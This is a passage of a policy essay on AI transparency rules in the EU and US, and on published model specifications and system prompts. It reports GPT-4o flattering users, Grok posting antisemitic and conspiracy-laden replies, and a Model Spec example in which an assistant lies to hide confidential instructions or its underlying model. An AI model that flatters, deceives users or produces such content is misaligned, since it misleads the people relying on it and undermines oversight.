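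Article 50(1) is the duty that users of assistants will notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) leave the format of the notice open, but a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough on its own, and neither is calling the product an "assistant" or stating only that it uses a large language model. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached, as with health advice and AI companions. It also expects chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks, as *Disclosure By Design* argued they should.

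Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that users are dealing with an AI, but the European Commission reads this exception narrowly. It can cover a coding tool available only to professional developers, but not a chatbot open to the general public if some users, such as children or older people, might not realise it is AI. Popular assistants will therefore need a notice even though nearly everyone knows they are AI. Such notices had little or no effect in the earlier experiments. The duty is more likely to matter on the telephone, where a customer may think the caller is human.

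Article 50(4) has a large exception for text. Publishers don't need to label an AI-written article on politics or health if a person has reviewed it or an editor has control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that checking spelling and grammar doesn't count as review. The detailed labels in Prajod and colleagues' news experiment stated that human editors had reviewed the articles, so a real newspaper whose editors had done so could probably have published them without a label.

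Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe what a system is for, how accurate it is, and when it may fail. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit. Providers give this information to the deployer, so a university would receive the accuracy figures for an essay grader, but its students might never see them. A separate duty requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. A university that scores exams with AI will therefore have to make roughly the same disclosure that lowered students' trust in a professor in Schilke and Reimann's experiment, but it won't have to tell them how well the system grades.

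Neither of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now take effect in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for systems such as exam graders, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it under the old rules until it significantly changes the design.

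Article 53 requires the makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most assistants, to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build products on the model. The main item they have to publish is a summary of their training content, from which a user can learn almost nothing about how well the assistant works. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

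National authorities enforce most of Article 50, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

### The United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, so its main transparency duties come from the states. California has separate laws for companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, and for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models.

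| Law | Who discloses | To whom | What | When and where | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | Users | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person could think it human | In the chat; for known minors, again at least every three hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The public | A safety framework (large developers only) and a report on each new model | On the developer's website; the report by the time of release | In force since 1 January 2026 |
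| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | The public | A safety framework | Published by the developer | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | The public | A safety framework | Published by the developer | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

SB 243 resembles Article 50(1) but covers far fewer products. It excludes, for example, customer-service bots and tools that people use only for work. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest taking a break in the repeated notice. Operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

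The frontier laws deal instead with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and limit these risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Anyone can read the published documents, but users will learn little from them about whether an assistant gets tax questions right or tends to flatter people.

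### Rules on behaviour and commercial purpose

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary EU code, contains the most detailed request for information about behavioural design. It is for makers of the most capable models, those the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Companies that sign it agree to write a report on each model before releasing it. The report must give the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse requests. It must also include the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

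The report is close to a complete design disclosure, but signatories of the code submit it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They can use a public web link or a secure private channel. Under the code, they also publish a summary of the report if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some companies voluntarily publish their principles or system prompts. US federal purchasing rules cover what suppliers tell government agencies.

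Even the AI Office may not receive a full description of a model's intended behaviour. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the description is meant to help the Office judge whether a company is controlling systemic risks. Companies would then have to include only the intended behaviour that could significantly affect those risks. On this reading, a company should explain whether a model that refuses to help build bombs may still give general information about them. It could probably leave out how readily the model criticises a student's argument, the behaviour that matters in the peer-agent study.

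The code also does not cover many products that companies build on someone else's model. Chan thinks it covers the system prompts of the model maker's own products but is unlikely, in general, to cover those of other developers. Yet a product's distinctive behaviour often comes from its own system prompt, as with the argumentative debate partner and the campaign chatbot. If small companies sold those two chatbots, the prompts would probably not appear in any report to the AI Office.

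Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to explain how they comply with the AI Act. Chan expects the code to be the benchmark for them too. The code has limited legal force because, as the European Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus, following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

Rules about commercial purpose reach users more directly. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, hiding a commercial intent is a misleading omission if the intent isn't clear from the context and the omission could change what a consumer decides to buy. A shop could break this rule if its AI assistant is presented as a neutral adviser but promotes the most profitable laptop. Utah's HB 452, a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, is more specific. A chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation must identify the advertisement and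 disclose any sponsorship or business connection.

In its guidelines, the European Commission wants people who deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, to be told that the agent is an AI and whom it is acting for. A landlord who receives a message from a tenant's agent, for example, would learn that it represents the tenant. Article 50(1) mentions only the first disclosure, so this is one of the points on which a court might disagree with the guidelines.

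Lawmakers elsewhere have considered a system's purpose but required disclosure only of what the system is. California's 2018 bot law applies when someone uses a bot to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. The operator avoids liability by disclosing that people are dealing with a bot, and doesn't have to disclose the bot's aim. Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use AI to read emotions or sort people by their physical features, but the European Commission explains that the notice needn't state the purpose.

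A few laws require companies to disclose small parts of a system's design. SB 243 requires operators to publish how their chatbots handle conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms explain the main factors that determine what their recommendation systems show, but those systems choose posts or products and don't usually talk to users.

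None of the laws covered here requires a company to tell users in general how readily its assistant agrees, objects or flatters. Under the AI Act, a company that offered the argumentative debate partner to European students today would have to tell them that it was an AI, but not that it was designed to push back. Consumer law might require the second disclosure, at least if students paid for the service. Sellers have to describe a service's main characteristics before a customer signs up, and the European Commission accepts that being driven by AI may be one of them. A tendency to disagree with the customer is arguably another, though no authority seems to have tested that interpretation. Even if the duty applies, a seller could meet it on a sales page long before the first conversation.

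### What transparency is supposed to achieve

Whether a fall in perceived ability counts against a transparency law depends partly on the law's purpose, and the stated aims support different answers. Article 1 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, goes further, stating that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". If the aim is for more people to trust and use AI, a notice that makes assistants seem less able works against it.

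However, the European Commission's aims for Article 50 itself could require lowering people's trust in AI. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* include the aim of helping people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". The longer text adds the aims of avoiding overreliance and reducing deception, manipulation and fraud. By this standard, it would be a success if a user who had trusted a poor assistant too much came to trust it less.

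The Commission also writes of trust in the "information ecosystem", which differs from trust in a product. If readers know that publishers label deepfakes, they may trust an unlabelled video more and a labelled one less, as the system intends. But if many deepfakes carry no label, readers who take a missing label as a sign of authenticity will be easier to fool than before.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the state's SB 53, similarly argued that more transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. Accountability and trust can conflict, since a published framework with an obvious gap should make people trust the developer less.

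The notice the Commission requires does not fit its aim of calibrating trust, because "You are interacting with an AI system" contains no information about performance. It can correct someone who thought they were talking to a person, but users of a good assistant and a bad one get the same message. The closest EU rule to an accuracy disclosure is Article 13, which doesn't apply yet and requires the figures to go to deployers rather than users. The think tank interface's *Position Statement* calls disclosure under Article 50 necessary but not sufficient for trust in AI. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on an adviser that nobody had told them was an AI.

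### Do people use the information?

Legal scholars disagreed about whether laws should rely on disclosure long before chatbots. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against it in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), which covers areas such as loans, medical consent and consumer contracts. They argue that disclosure depends on too many things going right. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to notice it, understand it and apply it to a decision they may never have faced before. If half of users notice a message, half of those understand it and half of those can use it, the message helps one user in eight.

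They also argue that simpler wording won't solve the problem, because some choices are complicated and a short notice has to leave out what makes them so. Descriptions of an assistant's behaviour have the same difficulty. Chan mentions one developer's document with more than 30 principles and over 800 pairs that could conflict. A document needs at least 41 principles to contain that many pairs. A banner couldn't explain all those conflicts, and one that listed only the principles would omit what the assistant does when honesty and caution conflict.

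Evidence from online shopping supports the claim that people skip long disclosures. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Few users are likely to read a frontier developer's safety framework either, unless it differs from a licence agreement in some way that draws readers.

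A one-line AI notice doesn't have that problem, but it does compete with other disclosures. As Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, a notice that would work well on its own may fail as one of dozens in a day. The European Commission acknowledges the risk of "banner blindness" and asks providers to adapt notices to the situation, which is one reason it usually accepts a single notice.

People can also misuse a disclosure that they do read. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could inspect it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company could likewise become less careful about its assistant's bias towards the company's products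 after warning users about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice did make people discount a chatbot's arguments, but their chatbot had no way to exaggerate in response, whereas a company could change its chatbot's instructions after warning users.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a document can be useful even if few consumers read it. Regulators, journalists, researchers and competitors have the time and skill to read long documents, and consumers may hear only their conclusions. The Commission takes the same view of machine-readable marks on AI-made content, and lists independent researchers, civil society groups and the media among those who benefit. Most of them will need software to see the marks.

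Publication can also discipline a company directly, because other people can compare the company's conduct with what it published. Chan's example is OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o after seeing that its flattery of users conflicted with the behaviour the company intended. OpenAI might have withdrawn the update without a written standard, though, since users were also complaining about the flattery. Chan also suggests that the AI Office compare the system prompts that companies submit with those that outsiders have extracted from the products. Users would benefit from either check without reading anything themselves.

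Restaurant hygiene grades are a common example of this kind of discipline. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. The health improvement is now doubtful, because *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. Restaurants and inspectors may have raised the scores without improving kitchen hygiene as much. An AI developer could similarly rewrite its published principles without changing its model, unless someone tests the model against them.

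The two sides' arguments concern different readers, so they disagree less about AI than it may seem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections are strongest against notices meant to help a user make a better decision on the spot. The defenders' reply supports putting detailed information where experts can find it, which could justify SB 53's published frameworks but gives no reason to show them in a chat window. The reply also counts against part of the EU code. If a company sends its behavioural specification to the AI Office privately, journalists and researchers can't check it, and only one regulator can hold the company to account.

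Most users won't read a detailed public document, so it is unlikely to change their view of an assistant's ability directly. It could affect their view through news coverage, where reporters choose which parts to mention and are more likely to write about a model that breaks its developer's rules than one that follows them. The experiments on design disclosure don't capture this, since their participants read a description from the researchers just before using the assistant.

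## Published behaviour documents and system prompts

Some developers publish information that the laws don't require, including how readily an assistant should object or flatter. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its models' intended behaviour in a long document called the Model Spec. Anthropic has a similar document for its assistant Claude, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, also publish system prompts. These are the fullest public accounts of how well-known assistants are meant to behave, and they are much longer than anything participants read in the experiments on design disclosure.

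### What the documents cover

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every rule and instruction a level of authority in a "chain of command". Nobody can override the "root" rules at the top, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. A company building a product on the model can change the defaults below these, and users can change some of them too. Context alone can override the weakest rules. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

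Anthropic also combines a few fixed prohibitions with defaults but leaves more to the model's judgement. The table compares the October 2025 Model Spec with *Claude’s Constitution* from January 2026.

| Situation | OpenAI's intended behaviour | Anthropic's intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing | Refuse where safety rules require it, and otherwise follow instructions | Never help with a short list of extreme harms, and weigh costs and benefits elsewhere |
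| Disagreeing | Challenge the user respectfully, and don't change a factual answer to please them | Give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, without flattery or white lies |
| Deferring | Put OpenAI's instructions first, then the product developer's, then the user's | Generally trust Anthropic most, then product developers, then users, but refuse seriously unethical requests from any of them |
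| Withholding an opinion | Take no side on most moral questions, but call slavery and genocide wrong | Don't generally volunteer opinions on divisive political questions |

Some of these rules could affect how able an assistant seems. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica. OpenAI counts "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as a bad answer. In the good answer, the assistant explains that company policy forbids it and offers to critique the user's own stories. A user who reads only "can't" might conclude that the assistant doesn't know how. Anthropic similarly doesn't want Claude to weaken an answer deliberately and present it as its best. Doing so would make a refusal look like incompetence.

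The two companies also differ on how an assistant should withhold an opinion. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, one of OpenAI's model answers begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Users might see the first answer as a limitation of the software and the second as tact or evasion.

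Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also use phrases such as "I think" when it may well be wrong, but by default it should not express its uncertainty as a percentage. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Such rules could work as accuracy disclosure within the conversation, because a model that follows them well would show users which answers to doubt.

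### What users can learn by asking

An assistant that explains its own rules, as in the erotica example, could tell people what the document says even if they would never read it. But under the October 2025 rules, users couldn't always rely on the answer. The assistant should refuse to reveal explicitly confidential instructions, and should even lie if refusing would reveal them. OpenAI's example is a secret ban on the word "delve". The company expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

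A more ordinary example is a product called Fred, whose developer doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI's sample answer to a user who asks is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." A developer can also have the assistant argue against affirmative action without telling users that this replaces the neutral default. OpenAI warns that some such deception breaks its usage policies. Even so, someone who has read the whole Model Spec may not know how a particular product built on the model will behave.

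OpenAI makes a stronger commitment for ChatGPT itself, promising in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise the assistant's objectivity.

### Where models depart from the documents

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI gives several reasons:

- Training may not have caught up with a change to the document.
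- Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour.
- No training process can cover every situation that users create.
- A model may behave well in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe how its models should behave zero to three months ahead. The document is therefore partly a description and partly a plan, and readers can't always tell which they are reading. To check whether its models behave as described, the company has released test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer rules.

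Anthropic likewise warns on its current page for the constitution that Claude may not live up to the document, and promises to be open about this, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. It also says that the constitution is for its main, generally available models, and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

ChatGPT's behaviour departed from OpenAI's published rules in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattery, so users could cite it as evidence that the behaviour was unintended. But until the withdrawal, users who had read and believed the rule had more reason to take ChatGPT's praise at face value.

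OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that small trials had suggested users liked the new version, while some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had not been testing specifically for flattery when deciding whether to release updates. The trial results fit the experiments in which people trusted flattering assistants at least as much as more accurate ones.

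### Published system prompts

A system prompt should be closer to what an assistant does than a long statement of principles, because the model receives the prompt in every conversation. Anthropic began to publish its system prompts in August 2024. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) compared them to documentation that AI companies had never thought to publish elsewhere.

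The disclosure is only partial, however. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. The published prompt also doesn't apply to products that other companies build on Claude. Someone who reads it to find out why Claude behaved oddly may therefore be reading different instructions from the ones Claude received.

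xAI started publishing its prompts after a public failure. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in replies on the social network X to people who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on, according to the news report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. One of them told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical". The reporters found few other major AI companies that had published theirs.

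Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI again blamed its instructions, which had included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noticed that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He called the company's manual process for updating that history inadequate and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically.

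Publication helped here only because xAI had also revealed the faulty line, so Willison could compare it with the published history and find that the history was incomplete. Before that, anyone who used the published prompts to predict Grok's behaviour would have had no warning.

Neither episode shows how publication affects trust. Users learned about the fault and the company's response at about the same time, and many had seen the bad replies for themselves. If trust in Grok fell after xAI published its prompts, the antisemitic posts would be a more obvious cause than the publication.

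### What US agencies ask suppliers to disclose

Federal purchasing rules give developers another reason to disclose an assistant's design. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

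On this wording, a supplier whose model has a political slant could meet the neutrality principle by making the slant easy for users to see. The order allows suppliers to do this by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. It also directs the government to avoid, where practicable, requiring sensitive technical data such as the model's internal numerical settings.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued detailed guidance in a memorandum called *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies buying a language model must ask for at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guides for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more where they need it, including information about system prompts and tests for bias. Agencies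 had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

Most of this information goes to the officials who choose the product, although the title mentions public trust. Government employees who use the assistant might see the guides, but a supplier can satisfy the agency without showing the public anything new. The rules also deal mainly with bias and factual reliability, so an official may learn that a model's answers on taxation are balanced but not whether it would criticise a weak policy memo.

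### Who reads these documents

No published study seems to have measured how many users read a behaviour document or system prompt, or whether reading one changes their trust in an assistant or their view of its ability. The available evidence is indirect.

The length of these documents must put many people off reading them. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec was 63 pages long, up from about 10, according to the news report *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, it would take an hour and three-quarters to read. The report's subtitle mentioned Stalin, erotica and trolley problems, which are newsworthy but don't help someone decide whether to trust ChatGPT with a cover letter.

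Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, which learns from it in training, and chose precision over accessibility. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers. One of OpenAI's criteria for success is that people inside and outside the company can form accurate expectations of its models' behaviour. But the tests it released with that statement measure only whether the models follow the document. To check this criterion, OpenAI would have to test whether people who have read the document predict the assistant's replies more accurately than people who have not.

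OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 members of the public gave feedback on model behaviour and proposed rules. This feedback can improve the rules, but it doesn't show what ordinary users would read on their own or how reading it would affect them.

Grok's prompts have attracted some interest from programmers. By October 2025, about 3,600 people had starred them on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with about 50,500 for the company's release of an early Grok model, according to xAI's page there. A star is a kind of bookmark, so it doesn't show that someone read the file, and people can read it without leaving one.

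In the closest experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a campaign chatbot's actual instructions, which halved the chatbot's effect on their opinions. But those instructions revealed a hidden aim, and the researchers did not ask how capable the chatbot seemed. Anthropic says its own system prompt gives Claude up-to-date information and encourages it to discuss topics factually, so readers have much less reason to be suspicious.

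### One rule in three formats

Developers could also present the same rule in a shorter form, as the table does for OpenAI's rule about moral questions. The table's wording is new, but the content comes from the October 2025 Model Spec, and OpenAI's notes on later updates list no change to this rule.

| Format | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Document passage | "On moral questions, the assistant normally presents the relevant facts, laws and viewpoints without taking a side, because people should form their own opinions. It makes an exception for grave violations of human rights, such as slavery, which it calls wrong. If you ask for the case for one side, it should generally write it, even if you disagree with that side. Companies that build products on the model can change these defaults." |
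| Notice in the chat window | "This assistant doesn't usually take sides on moral questions." |
| Practical guidance | "To test your view, tell the assistant what you think and ask it to argue the other side." |

No experiment has compared these formats, so we can only reason about how they affect perceived ability. Suppose a student asks whether euthanasia should be legal and gets a balanced summary. If the student thinks the assistant was unable to reach a conclusion, the notice could make it seem more able by explaining that neutrality is a rule. But a student who was impressed by how carefully it had weighed both sides might think less of it after learning that it does this by default. These opposite effects could leave the average opinion little changed.

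Few people would read the document passage. Those who did might find the rule more sensible because the passage gives a reason and an exception, but it also gives them more to disagree with and more promises that the assistant might break.

The practical guidance works differently, because it changes what the student asks for. In the earlier model, a user's estimate is a weighted average of the latest result and the user's idea of how the system works. Suppose the student weights both equally, thinks a system like this should be right 70% of the time, and gets a summary that suggests 60%. The estimate is then 65%. If the student follows the guidance and gets an excellent counterargument that suggests 90%, the estimate rises to 80%. If the counterargument is poor and suggests 40%, the estimate falls to 55%.

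Guidance should therefore raise users' trust in a capable assistant and lower it in a weak one, at least if they can tell a good argument from a bad one. That would make their trust better calibrated, whereas the notice would be the same for both assistants. But a fluent, false argument could impress the student just as much, so the guidance might need a second sentence about checking the facts.

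Researchers could randomly assign people to one of the three formats or to no disclosure, use both a strong and a weak assistant, and ask people to rate the assistant's ability before and after their first conversation. If this reasoning is right, the guidance should have little effect on the first rating but raise the second rating for the strong assistant and lower it for the weak one.
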